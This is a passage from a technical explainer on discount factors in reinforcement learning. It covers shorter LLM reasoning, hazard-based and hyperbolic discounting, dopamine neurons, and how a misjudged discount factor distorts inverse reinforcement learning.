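| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328.4 | 257.7 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134.3 | 716.3 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,263.9 | 800.1 |
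| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 553.7 | 318.1 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,059.9 | 707.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737.5 | 582.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891.4 | 699.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522.1 | 437.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 797.6 | 684.0 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. On GSM8K and MATH, where the averages cover three training runs, accuracy changed by at most 0.27 points. The large gains on AMC and AIME are much less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there is fewer than two extra correct answers on average. On the Olympiad problems, both models did slightly worse.

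In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts below the threshold. However, the theorem is about the best policy in a set, and none of these models is as accurate as it could be, so the evidence that shorter answers were nearly as accurate comes from the experiments.

### Is this a preference?

Even if these designers had a model with the highest possible accuracy, they would still prefer an equally accurate one that was more concise. The discount therefore reflects something they want, unlike the 0.99 in DQN or the rising γ in OpenAI Five.

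Ayoub and colleagues lowered γ until accuracy was about to suffer, so its value depends on the model and the problems and doesn't measure how much they want short answers. If a stronger model could answer everything briefly without mistakes, they might use a lower γ without caring more about brevity. They want to save computation and waiting time, and the number of tokens is a convenient measure of both. They don't care less about a correct answer merely because it comes later.

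For an agent that uses tools, the designer must also decide what counts as a step. Ayoub and colleagues include tokens spent on tool use in their definition of reasoning tokens, but a designer could instead discount per tool call or per second. If an agent can finish a task with either 4,000 tokens and 2 searches or 1,000 tokens and 10 searches, and both plans always succeed, discounting per token favors the second plan, while discounting per tool call favors the first.

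| Plan | Value at 0.9999 per token | Value at 0.98 per search |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, 2 searches | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 searches | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Discounting per token favors plans with more searches and less thinking, and discounting per search does the opposite. If searches are slow or expensive and the designer discounts per token, the agent will cut back on thinking when it should cut back on searches. Someone who reads only "γ = 0.98" in the training settings can't tell which of the two the designer meant to reduce.

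## What a single value estimate mixes together

Someone who reads the training settings at least knows what γ was. Someone who sees only an agent's value estimate for a state knows less, because delay, danger, a small reward and a lack of data can all lower it. Suppose the estimate is 0.59. Any of these situations could produce it:

- The agent gets a reward of 0.59 immediately.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 five steps from now, and γ is 0.9. The value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59.
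- The agent gets a reward of 1 five steps from now and does not discount it, but has only a 90% chance of surviving each step. The probability of collecting the reward is also 0.9⁵ = 0.59.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 immediately, but has seen this only ten times. Its learning method averages those ten rewards with seven imaginary rewards of 0, which gives 10/17 = 0.59.

A small reward and a discount factor specify what the agent's objective counts and when. Survival odds are a belief about the environment, and that belief can be wrong. The shrunken estimate is an artefact of the learning method and would rise to 0.93 after a hundred observations. A low training discount can amount to a penalty on large values, which is a similar artefact.

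### Discounting and the chance of termination

Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but the environment ends the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does. To collect a reward t steps away, the agent must survive t steps, which happens with probability γ^t. Its expected total reward is therefore

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent that doesn't discount, but whose run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, has the same expected return as an agent that discounts by γ and is never interrupted. The Bellman equation shows this one step at a time. After receiving reward r, the first agent reaches the next state, worth V(s′), with probability γ. Otherwise the run ends and the future is worth 0. So V(s) is the expected value of r + γV(s′). This is true of every policy, so both agents rank policies the same way.

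In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied games in which every step carries some chance that play stops. This chance keeps the expected total payoff finite, just as a discount factor does. If play stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the average number of steps played, or ten at γ = 0.9.

Time preference and danger can also act together. If a designer discounts by 0.95 per step and the agent survives each step with probability 0.947, a reward loses about a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. The value estimates depend only on the product of the two numbers.

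The equivalence holds for average returns but not for single runs. The discounting agent always gets a discounted return of 0.59 from the reward five steps away. The agent in danger gets a return of 1 in 59% of its runs and 0 in the rest. An agent that maximizes the entropic risk measure with β = 1 would value the certain return at 0.59 and the risky one at 0.47. An algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns can therefore distinguish the two cases, while one that learns only the mean cannot.

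### Removing the danger

One way to separate belief from preference is to tell the agent that the risk of termination is gone and see whether it becomes more patient. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.7 now and a reward of 1 in five steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 0.7, and so does an undiscounted agent that expects a 10% chance of termination per step. Without the risk, the undiscounted agent values the later reward at 1 and waits, while the discounting agent still values it at 0.59 and takes the 0.7.

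The agent that combines a discount of 0.95 with a survival chance of 0.947 also starts to wait, but it values the later reward at 0.77. The remaining gap of 0.23 is due to time preference.

If the agent plans with a model of the environment, we can tell it the danger is gone by setting the probability of termination to zero and letting it plan again. A Q-learning agent has no separate number for the danger, because training has combined the survival odds with everything else in its value estimates. We have to remove the terminations from the environment, continue training and watch whether the values rise. More training can also raise an estimate that was low for lack of data, so we need a second agent, for comparison, that continues training with the danger in place.

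| Why the value is 0.59 | Value without the danger | Value after much more data, danger unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Discounting | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Survival odds | 1 | 0.59 |
| Too little data | 0.59 | about 1 |

We could also offer the agent a way to remove the 10% danger. An undiscounted agent that expects the danger should give up as much as 0.41 of reward now to remove it, because that raises the later reward's value from 0.59 to 1. A discounting agent should give up nothing, because nothing it does changes its γ. Lowering γ is therefore a poor way to make a robot careful, since it reduces the weight of the future without giving the robot any reason to avoid accidents.

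*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by William Fedus and colleagues, raises the related problem that the danger an agent faces usually depends on its policy, because some routes are riskier than others. The paper suggests that varying the discount with the state and action, as in Pitis's theory, may represent this better.

### When the size of the danger is unknown

So far the agent has known the chance of termination. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be in a dangerous environment, where it survives each step with probability 0.5, or in a safe one, where the probability is 0.99. Its chance of surviving t steps is the average of 0.5^t and 0.99^t.

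| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long | Chance that the environment is safe, given survival so far | Chance of surviving one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 66% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 80% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 97% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 45.3% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The danger is constant within each environment, but an agent that survives five steps is probably in the safe one, so an extra step of delay reduces a reward's value much less later on. Seen from the start, the agent's weights on future rewards fall steeply at first and then level off, as in hyperbolic discounting.

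Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that one kind of uncertainty gives exactly the hyperbolic curve. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the probability of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent doesn't know λ and assigns it the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes low rates more likely than high ones. Averaging over all rates gives

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

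Other beliefs about λ lead to other curves. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes a family of beliefs whose curves include both the exponential and the hyperbolic. The weight on a reward after a delay t is (1 + kt/n)^(−n), where k is again the average hazard rate and a larger n means less uncertainty about it. At n = 1 this is the hyperbolic curve, and as n grows it approaches the exponential curve e^(−kt). The table uses an average rate of 0.2 per day.

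| Delay | Very uncertain, n = 1 | Less uncertain, n = 4 | Known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 days | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 30 days | 0.14 | 0.026 | 0.0025 |

The hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example, with k = 0.2 per day, planned a month ahead to wait for $110 but took $100 when the day came. A person who fears that the payer will break the promise, at an unknown rate averaging 0.2 per day, starts with the same present values and makes the same plan. But if the payer hasn't broken the promise after 30 days, the payer looks more reliable, and the expected rate falls to 0.2/7, or about 0.029 per day. The $110 is then worth about $107, so this person still waits.

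The same curve can therefore come from a preference that leads to reversals or from a belief that doesn't. However, someone who meets a new payer each time starts again with an average rate of 0.2. They choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. An experimenter who compares fresh offers would see an apparent reversal, although this person would not abandon either plan.

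This also helps explain the criticism by Moghimi and colleagues that Fedus and colleagues' agent needed a time-dependent policy. An agent that has survived 50 steps has learned something about the danger and should be more patient than it was at the start, even in the same state.

### Learning many discount factors at once

Standard algorithms cannot learn hyperbolic values directly, because the Bellman equation needs a constant γ. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, the agent instead learns many exponentially discounted values and combines them. For k = 1, this works because

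∫ γ^t dγ, for γ from 0 to 1, equals 1/(1 + t)

The average of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and in general the average of γᵗ is 1/(t + 1). An agent can learn values for only a finite number of discount factors, so it replaces the integral over γ with a weighted sum.

Fedus and colleagues first tested this in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single decision. Path number i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but carry more risk. At the start of each run, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05. The agent trains with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then is tested with the hazard present and rewards undiscounted. The table compares the true expected reward, i/(1 + 0.05i²), with the value at γ = 0.975.

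| Path | Steps | Reward | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 2.14 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

With γ = 0.975, the agent chooses path 4, one of the best paths, although most of the agent's value estimates are wrong. If path 4 were closed and the agent had to choose between paths 2 and 8, it would pick path 2, which is worse. Averaged over all paths, the squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ.

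The hyperbolic agent's advantage was smaller when it was wrong about the hazard. With k at twice its true value, its error rose to 0.493. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution instead, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 at γ = 0.975, so a well-chosen constant discount factor did almost as well.

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong version of Q-learning, and tested it on 19 Atari games. It improved on the original Rainbow in 14 of them. But an agent that learned all the values and acted only on the one for a single fixed γ did about equally well. The improvement seems to come from the extra learning task, which trains the network to predict rewards over several horizons, rather than from hyperbolic choices. Atari games also have little of the hidden danger that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

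### Slow growth that looks like impatience

Danger and impatience are not the only reasons to take a reward early. Tannira and Bettencourt compare theories of waiting from biology, psychology, economics and machine learning, and trace discounting to three broad origins:

- Impatience itself, which much of economics and psychology assumes without explaining it.
- The hazard of not being able to collect the reward later, because the agent dies, the reward spoils or something else intervenes.
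- A standard of comparison that changes over time. With 3% inflation, $103 next year buys only what $100 buys today. In a population that grows by 1.8% a year, a child born a year later makes up a correspondingly smaller share of the population.

They also emphasize that a decision to wait depends on how fast the reward grows. Their rule is to wait while the reward's growth rate is above the discount rate and collect it when the two are equal. Suppose a reward starts at 0 and grows by 1 per step. Its growth rate after t steps is 1/t, so an agent with a discount rate of 5% collects it after 20 steps, and one with a rate of 10% collects it after 10.

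If the reward also spoils by 5% per step, its growth rate is 1/t − 0.05, and the agent with the 5% discount rate collects it after 10 steps too. An observer who doesn't know about the spoilage would conclude that the agent discounts at 10%. The decision depends only on the growth rate minus the discount rate, so slower growth and steeper discounting look the same. Spoilage could also explain a value of 0.59, since a reward of 1 that loses a tenth of its size at every step shrinks to 0.59 after five.

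Uncertain growth has a similar effect on anyone who dislikes risk. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, in a standard model, risk lowers the effective growth rate by ησ²/2, where σ is the volatility of growth and η measures risk aversion. With average growth of 5% a year, a volatility of 30% and η = 2, the reduction is 9 percentage points. Someone this risk-averse treats the reward as if it shrank by 4% a year and collects it immediately, even with no time preference.

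Dread can make people appear to have a negative discount rate. If someone discounts a loss by 5% a day, but each day of dreading it is as bad as 7.5% of the loss, they are better off taking the loss now. This could explain why many people in experiments choose to take losses immediately.

In another example, Tannira and Bettencourt model four groups of workers with the same risk of death and no other discounting. The more educated groups have wages that rise later and reach a higher level, so these groups retire later and look more patient, although all four have the same discount rate. The model gives realistic retirement ages of 62 to 67, but only if the annual risk of death at age 65 is about 0.7%, lower than the 1% to 1.6% in life tables.

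The risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those measured in people and animals, so it can't explain most impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that volatility, lost opportunities and having to meet basic needs could account for much of the difference. They show that these explanations are possible but have no new measurements of how much each contributes. They call for experiments that measure the hazards of waiting separately from how rewards grow, fluctuate and spoil.

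### What several discount factors can recover

An agent that learns values at two discount factors can reveal how far away a reward is. Suppose there is a single future reward of size r after t steps, and the learned values are 0.590 at γ = 0.9 and 0.328 at γ = 0.8. The values are r × 0.9^t and r × 0.8^t, so dividing one by the other removes r:

0.590/0.328 = (0.9/0.8)^t = 1.125^t

The left-hand side is 1.80, so t = ln(1.80)/ln(1.125) = 5. Dividing 0.590 by 0.9⁵ then gives r = 1. An immediate reward would have the same estimated value at both discount factors, whether the reward is really 0.59 or is larger but underestimated for lack of data.

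However, we cannot separate the survival odds from the size of the reward. If the agent survives each step with probability 0.9, both values shrink by the same factor, 0.59, so their ratio does not change. We still find a delay of five steps, but we calculate a reward of 0.59, which could be either a certain reward of 0.59 or a 59% chance of a reward of 1.

Values at two discount factors are also not enough to identify the rewards if there may be several. A single reward of 1 after five steps is worth 0.590 at γ = 0.9 and 0.328 at γ = 0.8, but so is a pair of rewards, about 0.36 after three steps and 0.69 after seven. A third discount factor distinguishes them, since at γ = 0.5 the single reward is worth 0.031 and the pair 0.050. In general, exact values at n different discount factors determine the expected rewards at n known times.

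Learned values contain errors, and even small ones can greatly change the calculated delay when the two discount factors are close together. A 5% error in one value changes the delay by 0.4 steps for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, but by almost five steps for 0.99 and 0.98.

Combining the values into one number loses this information again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) trained an agent on three grid tasks in a row. The agent learned values at ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a small network weighted each value according to the current state. The best single horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards, but 128 steps for a task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit.

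The combined agent scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 on every task. But in five runs of the last task, it gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on their own. It still collected the large reward in every run, even in cases where an ordinary agent with the favoured discount factor did not. The weights therefore don't reliably show how far ahead the combined agent plans.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

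Animals also seem to learn at several discount factors. Many dopamine neurons respond when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected, much like the temporal-difference error. A neuron that discounts steeply should respond only weakly to a cue for a late reward. Before researchers had measured these differences in discounting between neurons, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) simulated an agent made up of many small learners. Each learner discounted exponentially at its own rate, but the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically.

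Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 found evidence of this diversity in mice. Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in two behavioural tasks. According to Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, each neuron discounted exponentially at a fixed rate, but the rates differed between neurons. Researchers had dismissed this variation as noise. In simulations, agents with several discount factors also learned complex tasks more efficiently than agents with one. Uchida thinks the results support the idea that a sum of exponential curves produces hyperbolic discounting. The results show that the mouse brain has the components for this, but Masset says how it uses them to make decisions is still an open question.

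In the other study, Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues taught mice that different odours predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays. Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes recordings from dozens of dopamine neurons. Some responded more to cues for immediate rewards and others more to cues for delayed ones. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to late rewards, but the differences between neurons remained stable. A neuron's discount factor can therefore change with the usual timing of rewards, so measuring it once does not reveal a fixed preference of the animal. The change also does not show that the neurons track danger. To test that, experimenters would have to vary the chance of losing a delayed reward while keeping its size and delay the same.

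Discounting also differs between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in learning and choosing actions. Signals in the dorsolateral part discounted future rewards fastest, and those in the ventral part slowest. But since γ applies per step, a region could also appear to discount faster because its time steps are shorter.

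Some of the discounting may come from the neural circuit itself. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulating neurons that influence dopamine release produced a positive response followed by a larger negative one, as in a temporal-difference error. The ratio of the total positive response to the total negative one gives the circuit's γ, which was below 1. γ is therefore a physical property of the circuit, whatever purpose it serves for the animal.

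Sousa and colleagues also found differences between neurons that could help distinguish survival odds from reward size. Some neurons were optimistic, responding more strongly to unexpectedly large rewards, and others were pessimistic, responding more strongly to disappointments. Suppose an optimistic learner adjusts its estimate three times as fast after a good surprise as after a bad one, and a pessimistic learner does the opposite. For a guaranteed reward of 0.59, both settle at 0.59. For a 59% chance of a reward of 1, the optimistic learner settles at about 0.81 and the pessimistic one at about 0.32.

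The gap between them shows that the outcome is uncertain, but not why. The agent might die on the way, or the reward might be missing in 41% of cases. Moving the reward from five to ten steps away would separate the two explanations. The chance of getting the reward would fall to 35% if the agent risks dying at every step, but would stay at 59% if the reward is sometimes missing.

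## Inferring an agent's goals when its discount factor is unknown

Sometimes an observer can see what an agent does but not its value estimates or training settings. The usual method is then inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the observed states and actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

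The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. One common model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that it takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how reliably the agent picks higher-value actions. Both models contain a discount factor, which the observer often has to guess.

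### A late reward that looks too small

In the two-loop example, an agent trained at γ = 0.8 takes a reward of 1 immediately and passes up a reward of 2 four steps later. Suppose an observer knows that the early reward is 1 but doesn't know the late reward, x. Taking the early reward is optimal only if xγ⁴ is at most 1, so the observer concludes that x is at most 1/γ⁴.

| γ assumed by the observer | Largest late reward that fits the behaviour |
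|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.999 | 1.004 |

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the late reward is worth at most 1.04 to the agent. If the designer wanted the reward of 2 and used 0.8 only to make learning easier, the observer has underestimated how much the late reward matters. A new agent that plans at 0.99 with the inferred reward will also go left, and it will earn half of what it could.

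The opposite mistake, assuming too low a discount factor, exaggerates how much the agent values the late reward. If an agent trained at 0.99 goes right, an observer who assumes 0.8 concludes that the late reward is at least 2.44.

### Rewards that an observer cannot tell apart

Here the observer had to infer only one number. If every reward is unknown, assuming the wrong discount factor can cause much larger errors, because many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour.

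Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is called potential shaping. At the discount factor γ₁, the additions over a run are

[γ₁Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ₁[γ₁Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The term γ₁Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so every policy keeps its rank. An observer who assumes γ₁ therefore cannot tell the original rewards from the shaped ones.

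Now suppose the agent's true discount factor is γ₂. We can split the addition into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping at γ₂, so it does not change which policies are optimal. The remaining term is an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for entering state s′. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the extra reward can be too.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with three states. The agent can go straight from the start to the end, or take a detour through a middle state. In a numerical version, the straight route gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives 0, the assumed discount factor is 0.99, and the true one is 0.98. The shaped rewards use a potential Φ of 1,000 for the middle state and 0 elsewhere.

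| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Straight route | 1 | 1 |
| Detour, first step | 0 | 990 |
| Detour, second step | 0 | −1,000 |
| Value of the detour at γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the detour at γ = 0.98 | 0 | 10 |

The agent goes straight. At the observer's assumed discount factor of 0.99, the rewards in both columns are equally consistent with this, but at the true value of 0.98 the shaped rewards make the detour ten times as good as the straight route. An observer who settles on the shaped rewards has therefore inferred a goal that would make the agent take the detour. If the true discount factor were 0.9899, the observer's error in the discount factor would be a hundred times smaller, but Φ = 100,000 would produce the same gap of 10.

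An observer who correctly assumes that the agent uses γ = 0.99 still can't choose between the columns. This ambiguity is harmless as long as everyone keeps using 0.99, but a new agent given the inferred rewards and γ = 0.98 may take the detour.

### How small an error is enough

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor, including models of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. If the observer assumes γ₁ and the agent uses a different γ₂, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The only exceptions are environments where actions never affect the next state.

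This theorem alone is less alarming than it sounds, because it requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate acknowledged that the policies will presumably be similar if the two discount factors are close. To study inexact matches, they needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are.

Simply subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together as numbers, but they make an agent do opposite things. Doubling every reward, on the other hand, changes the numbers a lot and the agent's behaviour not at all. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that gives every policy the same value, apart from a constant. It then scales both to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result lies between 0 and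 1:

- 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.
- 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order.
- About 0.5 means that they have almost nothing to do with each other. Most pairs of reward functions are about this far apart.

A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct.

The 2024 theorem is that if γ₁ and γ₂ differ, even only in the tenth decimal place, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, whichever discount factor we use to measure it. An observer who ignores the behaviour and guesses a reward of 0 everywhere is at a distance of exactly 0.5 from any true reward that gives the agent something to choose between. So in the worst case, careful inference with a slightly wrong γ is no better than that guess.

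The 0.5 comes from comparing two versions of the inferred reward, one with a huge potential added and one with the same potential subtracted. Both versions fit the behaviour at γ₁. At γ₂, the leftover extra reward dominates the rest of the reward and has opposite signs in the two versions, so they rank policies in almost opposite order. The distance between them is close to 1, so the true reward must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

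Misjudging β, the agent's reliability, is less dangerous than misjudging its discount factor. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who assumes the wrong β still recovers the correct ranking of policies, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards.

### When the error stays small

The theorem is about the worst case, so one bad reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Making a detour look better by 10 when γ is off by 0.01 required shaped rewards that included 990 and −1,000. Few people would accept rewards that large as an explanation of a choice worth 1. If no potential is larger than 10, the same error in γ adds at most 0.1 to the reward for each step, although these errors can add up over a long run.

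Skalse and Abate accept that their result may not hold if the observer can rule out such reward functions in advance. In 2023 they gave the extreme case in which only one transition has a reward, and argued that γ then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This seems right when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, γ can still determine whether a quick, unreliable route to the reward is better than a slow, reliable one.

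Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward with a set of parameters θ and assume that a unique θ fits the data best. They also assume that the behavioural models are strongly log-concave in θ, which roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Under these conditions,

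expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × difference in behaviour

The constant c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. The difference in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states the agent visits. If the only mistake is in the discount factor, this difference is at most

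2 × A × Rmax × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where A is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. The last factor is just the difference between the two effective horizons. As γ₁ approaches γ₂ it shrinks to zero, and the guaranteed error in the reward shrinks with it. However, the same mistake in γ matters more when γ is high. Confusing 0.80 with 0.81 changes the horizon by about a quarter of a step, while confusing 0.98 with 0.99 changes it by 50 steps.

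For example, we can turn the two-loop rewards into a single choice between 1 now and x after four steps. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.8 and x = 2, and the observer knows β. The observer can calculate the difference in value between the options, 1 − 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.18, from how often the agent takes the early reward. With another discount factor γ₁, the difference is 1 − xγ₁⁴, which has the same value when x = 2 × (0.8/γ₁)⁴.

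| γ assumed by the observer | Inferred late reward |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 |
| 0.81 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

A small error in γ leads to a small error in x, but a large error in γ makes the late reward, which is actually twice as large as the early one, look smaller.

Hong and colleagues tested a similar choice in three simulated grids. The agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth an unknown amount above 1, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The agent discounted more steeply than the observer assumed and so favoured the waypoint. The observer's estimate of the goal's value became less accurate as the agent's behaviour differed more from what the observer assumed, but small differences caused only small errors.

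These experiments had one unknown number, so potential shaping could not arise in them. The theory also excludes it by assuming a unique best fit. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues do give a navigation example where it fails. They also prove that if actions are continuous, a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model can still cause a large error in the inferred reward, but only if someone tailors the deviations to the exact actions in the dataset.

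The two groups therefore don't contradict each other. A small error in γ is probably tolerable when the observer already knows the form of the reward and has to estimate only a few numbers. If the observer allows any reward function, the same error can be serious, unless the algorithm happens to prefer simple explanations and the true reward is simple too.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

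No value of γ is correct for a person who discounts hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of joining a gym. The person buys a membership (reward −1), exercises (−16) and then enjoys the benefits (30), each taking one step. Going home is worth 0 at any point. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

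What this person does depends on how they deal with the conflict:

| Type of agent | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to its first plan | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at each step and expects to keep to it | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Takes its later change of mind into account | Goes home immediately |

With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. An optimal exponential agent that planned to go home straight after buying a membership would buy it only if the purchase itself were worth at least 0. An observer who watches the naive agent and assumes it discounts exponentially would therefore conclude that it likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind, when it actually dislikes paying and wanted to get fit.

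Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can recover an agent's reward function only up to a generalized form of potential shaping, even with unlimited data and knowledge of the exact discount function and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. Many reward functions remain possible, and they can make different actions best under another discount function. In nearly every environment where runs have a limited length, this happens whenever the two discount functions differ in how much the first step of delay reduces a reward's weight.

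Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both halve the weight after one step, so this theorem does not cover that pair. But after two steps the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4, and another theorem shows that some environments then cause the same problem. This is awkward for anyone who wants to help people act on their long-term goals, because a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour is not enough to work out which policy would be best for the same person with consistent preferences.

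### A shorter horizon inside the observer

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when there are few demonstrations, an observer can do better by using a discount factor lower than the agent's true one. The lower discount factor guards against overfitting, as it does for an agent with a poor model of its environment.

Their bound on the loss has the same form as the one Jiang and colleagues derived for planning, with the number of demonstrations in place of the number of samples. It too suggests that the best γ is often below the true one.

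Xu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid, with an expert whose true discount factor was 0.99. They counted the states where the policy derived from the inferred reward chose a different action from the expert's. The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. As the number of demonstrations grew, the best γ first fell and then rose again. With very few demonstrations, a high γ helped the algorithm predict what the expert would do in unseen states near the observed ones. With somewhat more data, overfitting became the larger problem, which favored a lower γ.

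An observer who doesn't know the agent's discount factor can find a good value for γ by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues tried 20 discount factors and held back 20% of the demonstrations for testing. This did almost as well as choosing γ with access to the expert's actions in every state.

The observer's chosen γ is again an algorithmic device, not an estimate of the expert's patience. The best γ changed with the number of demonstrations, even though the expert used 0.99 throughout.

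The test also measured only how well the observer could copy the expert. With plentiful data, one of the algorithms made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could match the expert's action in each state separately. As in Pitis's optimizing MDP at γ = 0, such a reward already reflects the future consequences of each action. An observer can use it to imitate the expert but learns little from it about which outcomes the expert was trying to reach.

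### What economists need to know to identify γ

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. They try to infer people's preferences from a series of decisions, often to predict how people would respond to a new policy such as a different car tax. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' standard model gives the same choice probabilities as a common model in inverse reinforcement learning. Economists interpret the model differently, though. They assume that people choose optimally but have reasons the observer cannot see, so their choices look partly random.

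The discount factor γ is hard to identify because there are more unknowns than observable quantities. In an environment with nine states, two actions and known transition probabilities, perfect data give the observer nine numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The unknowns are 18 rewards and γ. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, but this still leaves ten unknowns, so they usually assume a value for γ as well. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still predict the effects of a new policy badly.

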